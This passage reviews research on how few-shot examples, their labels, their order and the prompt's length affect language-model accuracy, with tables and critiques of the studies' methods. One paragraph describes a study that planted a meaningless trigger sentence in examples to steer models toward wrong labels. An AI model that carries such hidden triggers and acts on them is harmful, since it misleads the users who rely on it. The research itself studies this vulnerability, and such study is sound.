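Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, compared methods by which a model writes advice for itself from its past attempts. (They are not the group that tested Qwen2.5-72B with 1,024 examples.) One of their baselines was a prompt with three worked solutions, chosen at random from successful attempts at other problems. On 200 problems from MATH500, these solutions had very different effects on three models of similar size. The scores are averages over five runs:

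| Model | No examples | Three worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 87.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B version) | 67.7% | 77.9% |

Ministral's loss of about 39 problems out of 200 is far too large to be noise, and much larger than the 4-point drop Gemini showed on MATH500 with 400 examples.

The effect depends on the task as well as the model. In MiddleMatch, the model must find the name between two given names in a list. Three solved examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 31.3% to 46.1% but lowered Ministral's from 62.0% to 49.5%. On HotpotQA, which requires answering questions from several passages, Ministral's score rose from 23.1% to 27.1%.

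Gemma 4's gain on MATH500 may have come mostly from the three worked solutions showing it how to format its answers. The model often failed to put its final answer in the required box notation, and the scoring program marked it wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had another model find the final answers in the failed responses, Gemma's score without examples rose from 67.7% to about 91%. They didn't rescore the responses it gave with examples in this way, so it is unknown whether the solutions helped or harmed Gemma's mathematics.

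### When a model answers the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues then gave Ministral solutions to problems that resembled the question, which made the result much worse. They took these solutions from training problems that the model had solved only some of the time. Such problems are harder, and their solutions were about three times as long as the random ones.

The researchers also noticed that Ministral sometimes solved one of the example problems again instead of the query. They measured this by counting wrong answers that matched the answer to an example. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy among all other responses.

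| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Answered an example | Accuracy in other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 87.5% | none possible | 87.5% |
| Three random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% | 80% |
| One similar | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% | 80% |
| Three similar | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% | 74% |

Ministral's score fell to 26.5% mostly because it answered the wrong question. When it addressed the query, it was right about 74% of the time, not far below the 80% it reached with the other two sets of examples. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different subsets of the problems. The 26.5% score is therefore a very poor measure of how well the model does mathematics.

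Cutting the similar examples from three to one restored accuracy to 68.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that excessive length contributed to the problem by making it harder for the model to focus on the important steps. But besides shortening the prompt by about two thirds, the cut also left only one other question that the model could answer by mistake.

The prompt with three random examples provides a partial check. It was about as long as the prompt with one similar example and contained three times as many questions, yet accuracy and the rate of wrong-question answers were nearly the same. This favours prompt length over the number of questions as the explanation, but not conclusively, because a single similar problem might distract a model as much as three unrelated ones. A better test would keep one similar example and add neutral text until the prompt reached 11,000 tokens.

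Clearer formatting might also help. Anthropic recommends putting examples inside labelled tags so that the model can distinguish them from the instructions. If tags stopped Ministral from answering the examples, the problem would be mainly how the prompt separated its parts, and a long prompt with clearly separated parts might do no harm.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the quality of the examples affects accuracy. They had a model write a variant of each MATH500 problem that could be solved the same way but had a different answer, and kept 318 variants after checking them. With the matching variant as the only example, accuracy was well above the score without examples. So a similar example can help a great deal when it is concise and its method applies to the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the search program selected examples by the question's wording and topic, which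 doesn't guarantee that the same method works.

The researchers then lengthened the prompt by repeating the good example or adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below its level with no examples. Since repetition adds no new or inferior content, they conclude that length alone can cause the decline. But each repetition also adds another copy of a question that the model might answer by mistake, and earlier results with Ministral showed that this is a real risk.

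### The scoring error on GSM8K

Formatting had distorted similar comparisons before, when the GSM8K scoring error described earlier made worked examples look more helpful than they were. In one case from Cheng and colleagues, the model put the correct answer, 6, in a box, but the script recorded 12.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed the role of format by removing parts of the examples while still using the faulty scoring. Accuracy fell as they replaced first the questions and then the solutions with "xxx". Once the questions and reasoning were gone, the examples helped only if they kept a closing phrase such as "So the answer is".

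They then corrected the scoring and tested prompts with eight worked examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, using seven methods to choose the examples. For recent models, the examples mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy. Changing the number of examples didn't help either. On GSM8K, a few combinations beat the zero-shot prompt by around 0.2 percentage points, or 2 or 3 of the test's 1,319 questions. On MATH, nearly all scored below it.

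Whether a model still gained from examples depended more on its ability than on its size. LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. Examples helped the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B despite their larger size, and they also helped the very small LLaMA3.2-1B. A worked solution can show a weak model intermediate steps that it struggles to produce, whereas a stronger model has probably seen many such solutions in training.

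Like Wang and colleagues, they tried better examples, with solutions from R1 and from Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model. These examples generally worked better than the traditional ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH with six Qwen2.5-Max solutions than it did zero-shot, but most of the improvements only reduced the disadvantage of using examples.

### Do models copy the examples or ignore them?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples. In most of their tests, accuracy hardly changed when they replaced half of the text in the solutions with "XXX" or shuffled all the words. This seems to contradict the copying that Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues observed.

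Another of their results shows that the examples did affect individual answers. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy with eight examples as with none. It got 91 questions wrong both times, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. Adding the examples changed whether the model was right on 183 questions, about 14% of the test, but changed the number of correct answers by only one. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes. Equal scores with and without examples are therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the examples.

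The studies also differ in ways that make copying more or less likely. Traditional GSM8K solutions are short, and the questions are easy for recent models, so the models have little need to rely on an example. Wang and colleagues used much longer solutions and harder problems, and chose examples that resembled the question. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the rate of answers to the wrong question quadrupled when the examples were both similar and long. A model may well ignore a short solution to an easy problem but follow a long one that looks relevant.

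The strongest models of 2026 are largely untested in these studies. The largest model that any of the three groups tested with ordinary worked examples has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest that examples would add little on familiar kinds of mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that a few examples improve accuracy in its current models. Both could be right if the gains come from tasks with unusual requirements that the model can't infer from an instruction, such as the shop's rule of sending missing refunds to billing.

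## Experiments that change the content of the examples

A better way to find out why examples hurt accuracy is to keep their number fixed and change one property, such as their wording, labels or order. If accuracy then falls, the number of examples can't be the cause of the drop.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct examples can degrade a model's answers. They used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model labels positive or negative, and put 32 solved examples in each prompt. They then replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these with edited versions. Each edit reversed the opinion in the sentence, and they changed the label to match, so the example was still correct. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and changing "can" to "can't"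 makes it negative.

Every example came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the model was unlikely to mistake the task. As a control, the researchers replaced review sentences with facts that express no opinion, such as "The sun rises in the east". They averaged each result over 100 random draws. The table gives accuracy on ordinary review sentences when the prompt contains 32 examples, all of one kind.

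| Model | No examples | Original | Edited | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 (2B) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
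| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

With 32 correct but edited examples, Llama-2-7B scored almost 40 points lower than with no examples. The score fell mostly once more than half of the examples were edited. The model scored 98.5% with a quarter edited, 95.0% with half, and 80.3% with three quarters.

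The control rules out the explanation that the score fell only because the prompt had fewer original examples. Llama-2-7B scored 99.1% when irrelevant facts replaced 24 of the 32 examples, but 80.3% when edited reviews replaced them. Both prompts kept eight original examples, so the edited reviews must have done harm themselves. Those reviews were correctly labeled, while neither "positive" nor "negative" is a correct label for a fact about the sunrise, so correct examples did more damage here than meaningless ones.

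The test probably had only 110 sentences, since all the zero-shot scores are multiples of 1/110. A difference of a point or two would then be one or two sentences. The test was also very easy, and when a model already scores 100% without examples, adding them can only lower its accuracy.

### Ordinary examples on edited sentences

Ordinary examples did comparable damage when Qiu and colleagues ran the same prompts on edited test sentences:

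| Model | No examples | 32 original | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

Without examples, Llama-2-7B labelled 93.6% of the edited sentences correctly. Adding 32 ordinary, correct examples cut that to 48.0%. Of the 15 models tested, 11 did worse on the edited sentences with original examples than with none, and seven of those 11 lost more than 30 points.

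The likely reason is that 32 examples of one kind also fit a simpler rule than "judge the opinion". In ordinary reviews, a word like "wonderful" nearly always goes with the label "positive", so a model can choose the label from such words alone. In the edited reviews, words of praise often go with "negative". A model that learns either pattern will get the other kind of review wrong. Qwen2.5-32B's score of 37.3% fits this account, because guessing at random would score about 50% on a test with two possible answers.

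Results from mixed prompts also support this account. When eight of the 32 examples were edited, Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.2% on edited sentences instead of 37.3%, and it still scored 100% on ordinary ones. A few counterexamples were apparently enough to rule out the simple rule for this model, but not for Llama-2-7B, which only went from 48.0% to 51.9%. The account also fails for the two smallest recent models, Gemma 4 (2B) and Qwen3.5-2B, whose scores on edited sentences were lowest when all the examples were edited too.

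### When a correct example is useful

Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it. For example i in a set D, this is

usefulness = R(D without i) − R(D),

where R is the share of test questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose the shop's model misroutes 20 of 100 complaints with three examples in the prompt, and 15 after the shop removes the one about the missing refund. The usefulness of that example is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. It is a correct example that costs five points of accuracy. Whether an example is correct depends only on the example, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the questions in the test.

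To describe a prompt that contains both kinds of example, they use a mixture formula:

P(ρ) = (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρP₁

P₀ stands for the original kind of example, P₁ for the edited kind, and ρ for the edited share of the examples. With 8 edited examples out of 32, ρ is 0.25. A model may not give every example equal weight, so m stands for the edited examples' share of the total weight. If each of the 8 edited examples had three times as much influence as an original one, m would be 24/(24 + 24), or 0.5, although ρ would still be 0.25.

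Removing one edited example with weight w changes m to (m − w)/(1 − w). For small changes, this gives

usefulness ≈ −[w(1 − m)/(1 − w)] × s,

where s is the rate at which the error rises as m increases. If s is positive, the example is harmful. If s is negative because the test questions resemble the edited examples, the same example is useful. That matches the two sentiment tables for most of the models.

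The formula takes s as given, so it describes the harm without explaining it. The researchers also did not measure the weights or remove examples one at a time. If all 32 weights are equal, Llama-2-7B's scores imply that one edited example in a half-edited prompt has a usefulness of about −0.6 percentage points, which is less than one sentence on a 110-sentence test. Harm this small would be very hard to detect in a single example, but it adds up when many examples share the same pattern.

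### Logic, mathematics and model size

The logic and mathematics experiments used a gentler change that left the answers alone. For logic, Qiu and colleagues used ProverQA, in which a model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, added irrelevant facts to the problems and shuffled the order of the premises. A problem about Alice, a famous musician, might now also mention that Bob is one. The solutions stayed the same. These are the results on the hardest problems, averaged over five runs:

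| Model | No examples | 8 original | 8 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

Here, the edited examples usually helped less than the originals but more than no examples. On easy problems, the edits made almost no difference.

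The researchers conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable, but this partly reflects how they express the drops in score. They report drops of 10.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.1% for Llama-3.1-70B, each as a share of the model's original score. In percentage points, the drops are nearly the same, at 5.9 and 5.3.

For mathematics, they added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked word problems, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. They tested only the three Llama-2 models. On complex problems, editing all the examples cut the 7B model's score from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models' scores did not fall. On simple problems, the 7B model fell from 79.0% to 69.6% and the 70B model from 73.5% to 67.1%, but the 13B model improved slightly.

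Larger models tend to lose less when the examples are edited, but not always. In the sentiment test, the largest model in each family newer than Llama 2 lost less than one point. But Llama-2-70B lost more than Llama-2-13B, and Qwen3.5-9B lost about as much as Qwen3.5-2B.

The added facts and numbers also made the prompts longer, so some of the harm in logic and mathematics may come from length instead of the distracting content. This is less of a concern in the sentiment test, where an edit could be as small as changing "can" to "can't".

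### Shortcuts

A rule such as "words of praise mean a positive review" is a shortcut, a pattern that works on ordinary questions but fails on others. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) created shortcuts deliberately. They wrote prompts with four examples and added a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one particular label. They then added the same trigger to test sentences whose correct label was the opposite.

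With the trigger sentence, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 96.0% to 62.3% for OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, and from 90.1% to 68.3% for the much smaller OPT-1.3B. The same prompts had little effect on test sentences without the trigger, so the drop wasn't just due to the extra words making the examples less useful. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy, the reverse of the usual pattern in the sentiment experiment above. One possible reason is that a misleading pattern can lower accuracy only if the model detects it, and the smallest models of 2023 often didn't.

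Ordinary examples can have a similar effect without any planted trigger. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another. In one set of questions, the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer", although the words are almost identical. The second sentence does follow in half of the set, so relying on word overlap gives the right answer for that half and the wrong answer for the rest.

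The researchers gave the models three random examples from MultiNLI, an ordinary collection of such questions. They later ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with three examples drawn from the shortcut questions themselves. Its scores on the word-overlap set were:

| Examples in the prompt | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap misleads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| Three ordinary | 93.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% |
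| Three from the shortcut questions | 86.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

The ordinary examples raised the score on one half of the test by 24 points and lowered it on the other half by 45. On ordinary MultiNLI questions, they raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.7%, so an evaluator who used only those questions would have concluded that the examples helped.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples. Another possibility is that the examples simply made GPT-3.5-Turbo readier to answer "follows". It gave that answer to about 43% of the word-overlap questions without examples and to about 77% with three ordinary ones. This would also account for the better MultiNLI score, because without examples the model answered "neutral" too often. Questions with little word overlap could separate the two explanations. If the examples also caused more false "follows" answers there, the cause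 would be a general preference for that answer. (A third reading is cue competition, which memory experiments on language models can test more directly.)

The last row of the table shows that examples can also correct the problem. Yuan and colleagues write that even the examples from the shortcut questions did worse than no examples, but in their results for word overlap, those examples did better. Asking for reasoning also helped. When the three ordinary examples included worked reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.3% on the misleading half, close to the 77.3% it reached by reasoning without examples.

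Results were very different for other models. On the misleading half, ordinary examples without reasoning barely changed GPT-4's score, which went from 100% to 99.3%. LLaMA2-70B's score fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, while LLaMA2-7B's rose from 40.0% to 75.3%.

### Missing and unbalanced labels

The labels in a prompt can mislead a model even when the example texts are harmless. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested the extreme case, with eight examples that all carry the same label. The task was to decide whether a description fits a dog or a cat. With eight "cat" labels, six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they classified 51% to 86% correctly.

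The 12% score covers only the dog descriptions. A model that always answers "cat" would score 0% on those, but 50% on a balanced test. The finding is that the model stops distinguishing between the two classes, not that it performs worse than guessing.

The collapse can be sudden. Qwen3-8B still recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight example labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. The position of a single example with the other label also matters. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the query, but had no effect when it came first.

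Leaving a label out has a similar effect. Liu ran a version with four animals in which no example had the label "dog". Three models then identified 1%, 44% and 46% of the dogs, compared with 78% to 92% when the labels were balanced. The shop's one-shot prompt has the same problem, because "billing" was the only department it showed.

These were base models, which depend on examples to show which answers are permitted. The instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was much less affected when Liu used its normal chat format, with a gap of 18 points between balanced and one-sided labels. A second instruction-trained model showed a reversed pattern in its chat format, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to models as people normally use them.

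### Wrong labels

Min and colleagues found that random labels usually do little harm. These labels contain no rule, so a model that ignores them can still use the format and its own knowledge. Reversed labels test something different because they contain a consistent rule, and a model that follows it will get the original task wrong.

In Krishna Kumar (2025), *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% on eight classification tasks without examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically wrong. On SST-2, examples with wrong labels cut accuracy from 90.4% to 47.4%. But on a duplicate-question detection task, they raised it from 40.6% to 71.6%, close to the 78.4% the model reached with correct labels. Some of the benefit on that task evidently didn't depend on the labels being correct.

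Reasoning models can follow wrong labels much further. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave R1 32 examples from SST-2 and no instruction, then tested it on 100 sentences:

| Share of examples with wrong labels | Accuracy | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
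| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original labels, so R1 scored 6% because it consistently gave the reversed label. To do that, it had to judge the sentiment correctly and then reverse its answer, so the low score doesn't show that it lost the ability to recognise a positive review. Reversing the labels is also a sensible reading of the prompt, which gave no instruction to the contrary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher, at 47.4%, but its response was probably less capable, since it followed neither the original nor the reversed labels consistently.

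The reasoning lengths fit this interpretation. R1's reasoning was longest when three quarters of the labels were wrong, so that no simple rule fitted every example. It was about half as long when all the labels were wrong. In one response to a prompt with both correct and wrong labels, R1 settled on the theory that the label depended on whether the sentence had an even or odd number of e's.

### Order

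Reordering the examples keeps their content, number and total length the same. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. For each task they drew 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 different orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

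Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 1.97 percentage points, and swapping in different examples produced one of 2.25. Order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples, but neither had a large effect. The swing of almost 40 points that Zhao and colleagues saw in GPT-3 was an extreme case, not an average, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show how much models have improved.

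No order of examples was best in general. Li and colleagues could find a good order by testing up to 128 of them on a separate set of practice questions, but the best order for GSM8K did no better than a random one on the harder MATH problems, and vice versa.

Position had no consistent effect in the sentiment experiment either. Qiu and colleagues placed 24 edited examples at the start, in the middle or at the end of the 32. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest when they were at the start (83.4%) and highest when they were at the end (97.1%). Llama-2-7B scored 81.1% with them at the start, 74.8% in the middle and 77.5% at the end, compared with 88.2% when they were scattered at random. The researchers take this as a sign that the smaller model is especially sensitive to the last examples, but its score was slightly lower when the edited examples were in the middle. The 88.2% may also be an unreliable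 baseline, since the same random arrangement gave 80.3% in their main experiment.

### Do examples interfere with one another?

All these results concern patterns that run through a set of examples. An earlier study, *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), claimed that good examples can also spoil each other's effect. The researchers tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with the eight worked solutions commonly used for GSM8K. They ran every test question eight times, each time with a different solution as the only example. They called an example "positive" for a question if the model answered correctly, and "negative" if it didn't.

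The model scored about 83% with one positive example per question, but about 60% with all eight examples in the prompt, including the positive one. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to misleading examples and "interference" between examples.

However, the 83% is the share of questions that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts, while the 60% comes from a single attempt. An example counts as positive only if the model has already answered that question correctly with it, so the 83% does not measure how well the model does with one good example.

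A hypothetical model shows how large this effect can be. It has a 50% chance of solving any question, whichever examples it sees. If it tries each question eight times, with a different example each time, it will solve 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, of the questions at least once. That is its "positive example" score if we pick a successful example for each question. Adding a second example creates a new prompt, so the chance of success is 50% again and the score drops by half, even though the examples don't interfere with each other.

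Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added examples one at a time. On questions for which at least six of the eight examples were positive, the model got nearly 99% right with one positive example, and fewer as they added more positive ones. On questions for which at most one example was positive, they started with a negative example, and accuracy rose as they added more negative ones. They describe both results as counterintuitive, but selection alone predicts them through regression to the mean. A score that starts near 100% because of how the researchers chose the examples can do little but fall, and one that starts near zero can only rise.

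A comparison without this selection points the other way. With one example chosen at random, the model solved about 52% of GSM8K, and with all eight about 60%. On average, then, the seven extra examples helped. (The comparison of one optimised example with three ordinary ones on the penguin and date questions had a related problem.)

None of this proves that interference doesn't occur, only that the experiment can't detect it. A better experiment would choose the examples on one set of attempts and measure them on another. Researchers could write two versions of each question that need the same method but use different numbers. They would use the first version to find examples that work, and the second to compare three prompts:

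- one of the chosen examples alone
- two of the chosen examples together
- one chosen example plus neutral text as long as the second example

The score with one example would probably be lower in the second version than in the first, and the difference would show how much of the original 83% came from selection. If two examples then did as well as either one alone, there would be no sign of interference. If they did worse than either one alone, and also worse than one example with neutral text, the content of the second example would be responsible.

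## Length-matched controls and measurements inside models

A few-shot prompt is usually several times longer than the question alone, so a drop in accuracy may come from the extra length and not from what the examples contain. A length-matched control separates the two. The researcher replaces the examples with other text of the same length and measures accuracy, A, under three conditions: no examples, neutral text and examples. The total change then splits into two parts:

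A(examples) − A(none) = [A(neutral) − A(none)] + [A(examples) − A(neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of length and the second is the effect of content. Suppose the shop's model routes 85 of 100 complaints correctly with no examples, 80 with neutral text of the same length, and 82 with examples. Adding the examples lowers accuracy by three points overall, because their length lowers it by five and their content raises it by two.

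### How much length alone costs

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports experiments that put filler between a problem's facts and its question. To check that the model could still find the facts, the researchers asked it in a separate run to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited both correctly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, about as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

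Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also blocked it from attending to the filler at all. The filler then did nothing except increase the distance between the facts and the question. Llama still lost accuracy:

| Test | No filler | Change with 3,750 tokens | Change with 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −11.0 | −50.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.1% | −1.7 | −19.6 |
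| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 62.8% | −11.3 | −21.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% | −5.5 | −50.0 |

Larger commercial models mostly lost less when the filler was blank space. With 7,500 tokens of it, GPT-4o dropped 7.0 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 7.7 on GSM8K. (A Claude model lost 41.7 points on MMLU, but the paper lists identical results for it on two other tests, so at least one row is probably a copying error.)

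Few-shot prompts are rarely as long as 30,000 tokens. Adding three random worked solutions cut Ministral's MATH500 score by 19 points, and those prompts averaged 3,859 tokens. At about that length, the blocked filler lowered Llama's GSM8K score by less than 2 points. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that length was not the main cause of Ministral's loss.

Irrelevant text in a long prompt can also make reasoning models stop thinking sooner. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five such models on the GPQA Diamond science questions in several settings. In one, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the question. In another, the chat already contained a different problem and its answer, which is close to a prompt with one example.

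| Model | Question alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 73.2% |

All five models reasoned for less time in both settings. With Shakespeare in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 3,711 tokens of reasoning on average instead of 10,762. For Qwen3-32B on MATH500, most of the reduction came after the model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

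To test whether the irrelevant text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write that part again. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases when the prompt held only the problem, and in 46% when the prompt also held 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference came from the prompt. Worked examples may harm reasoning models partly by making them stop reasoning sooner, even when the models copy nothing from the examples.

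The kind of filler also matters. *VeriWorld* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes an experiment that adds 750 words of filler to a scene description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 20 trials when the filler was ordinary prose, but in only 7 when it was repetitive. Neither filler changed the results of the other seven models by more than one trial. A researcher who used only the repetitive filler would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles longer prompts badly.

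In other cases, a control rules out length as the main explanation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that models did worse when a question had very many answer options. Accuracy stayed largely stable when the researchers padded the prompt without changing the options, and similar options caused most of the drop.

### Ten models on two tasks

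In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) used a length-matched control to study what examples change inside a model. The study covers 12 open models and two tasks in Ukrainian: sorting 204 news texts into seven topics, and predicting which of seven outcomes a court reached in 196 cases. The prompts with examples were 5 to 8 times longer than those without. Two models gave invalid answers, leaving ten with usable scores.

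| Model | News, no examples | News, examples | Legal, no examples | Legal, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3% (1) | 55.9% (9) | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% (2) | 72.5% (4) | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% (3) | 59.3% (5) | 36.7% | 41.3% |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% (4) | 77.0% (1) | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% (5) | 75.0% (2) | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% (6) | 73.0% (3) | 24.0% | 33.7% |
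| Granite 8B | 33.3% (7) | 56.9% (8) | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4% (8) | 58.3% (6=) | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9% (9) | 58.3% (6=) | 20.4% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% (10) | 54.4% (10) | 29.6% | 34.7% |

On average, examples raised accuracy by 23.9 points on news and 3.4 points on the legal cases. Much of the news gain probably came from the models learning which answers were acceptable. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples, about half of what random guessing among seven topics would give, so it probably gave many answers that the scoring didn't accept.

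Llama fell from first place to ninth on news when examples were added, because it lost 2.4 points while most of the other models gained more than 20. An evaluator who ran only the version with examples would rank Llama below Falcon3 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters and scored half as high without examples.

The evidence that examples made any model worse is weak. The table has only three declines. With examples, Llama got five fewer news texts and two fewer legal cases right, and Qwen3 14B got one fewer legal case right. Ovcharov found none of these declines statistically significant using McNemar's test.

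### Measuring the shift in a model's internal state

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. According to a common idea, which Ovcharov calls the distortion hypothesis, examples push the hidden state away from the right answer, so a larger push does more harm.

The study measured the hidden state h at the point where the model is about to answer. The cosine of two such lists, written cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The shift that examples cause is therefore

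shift(examples) = 1 − cos(h with no examples, h with examples).

Ovcharov then replaced the examples with random tokens of the same total length and measured the shift again. The difference is meant to isolate the effect of content:

content shift = shift(examples) − shift(random text).

For Llama, the shift was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, which leaves a content shift of 0.067. By this measure, 79% of Llama's shift was due to length. For Granite, the figure was only 14%. (The paper's conclusion gives the general range as 40% to 79%, but its own table implies 11% to 79%, with only three of the 12 models above 40%.)

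Across the ten models, the content shift had a rank correlation of +0.65 with the gain from examples on news. A value of +1 would mean the two orderings were identical. Models with a larger content shift tended to gain more, the opposite of what the distortion hypothesis predicts. With only ten models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Matsutani and colleagues also found that a large shift need not be harmful. As they added solved fruit puzzles, the hidden states moved further and accuracy rose. The movement was nearly at right angles to the part of the hidden state that represented the grid, so the examples did not simply distort the model's representation of the grid.

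Ovcharov's evidence for the content shift as an explanation is weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- The raw shift already points the same way. Ovcharov contrasts +0.65 with a correlation of only +0.20 for the shift before subtracting the effect of random text, but that appears to be a different kind of correlation. Ranking the models in the same way gives about +0.4 for the raw shift. The control strengthens the pattern but does not reverse it.

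- The content shift mostly follows how badly a model did without examples. Its rank correlation with zero-shot accuracy on news is about −0.83, and with few-shot accuracy only about −0.2. A model that doesn't know which answers are acceptable has more to learn from examples, so its hidden state may change more and its score has more room to rise.

- Subtracting the two shifts doesn't cleanly separate length from content. Examples and random text could move the hidden state equally far in completely different directions. The content shift would then be zero even though the content made a large difference. Comparing the hidden state under examples directly with the one under random text would avoid this.

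- Random tokens differ from examples in more than meaning, as Ovcharov acknowledges. They have no grammar and are very hard to predict. Real sentences that are irrelevant to the task, like the plain facts in the film-review experiment, would be a closer match.

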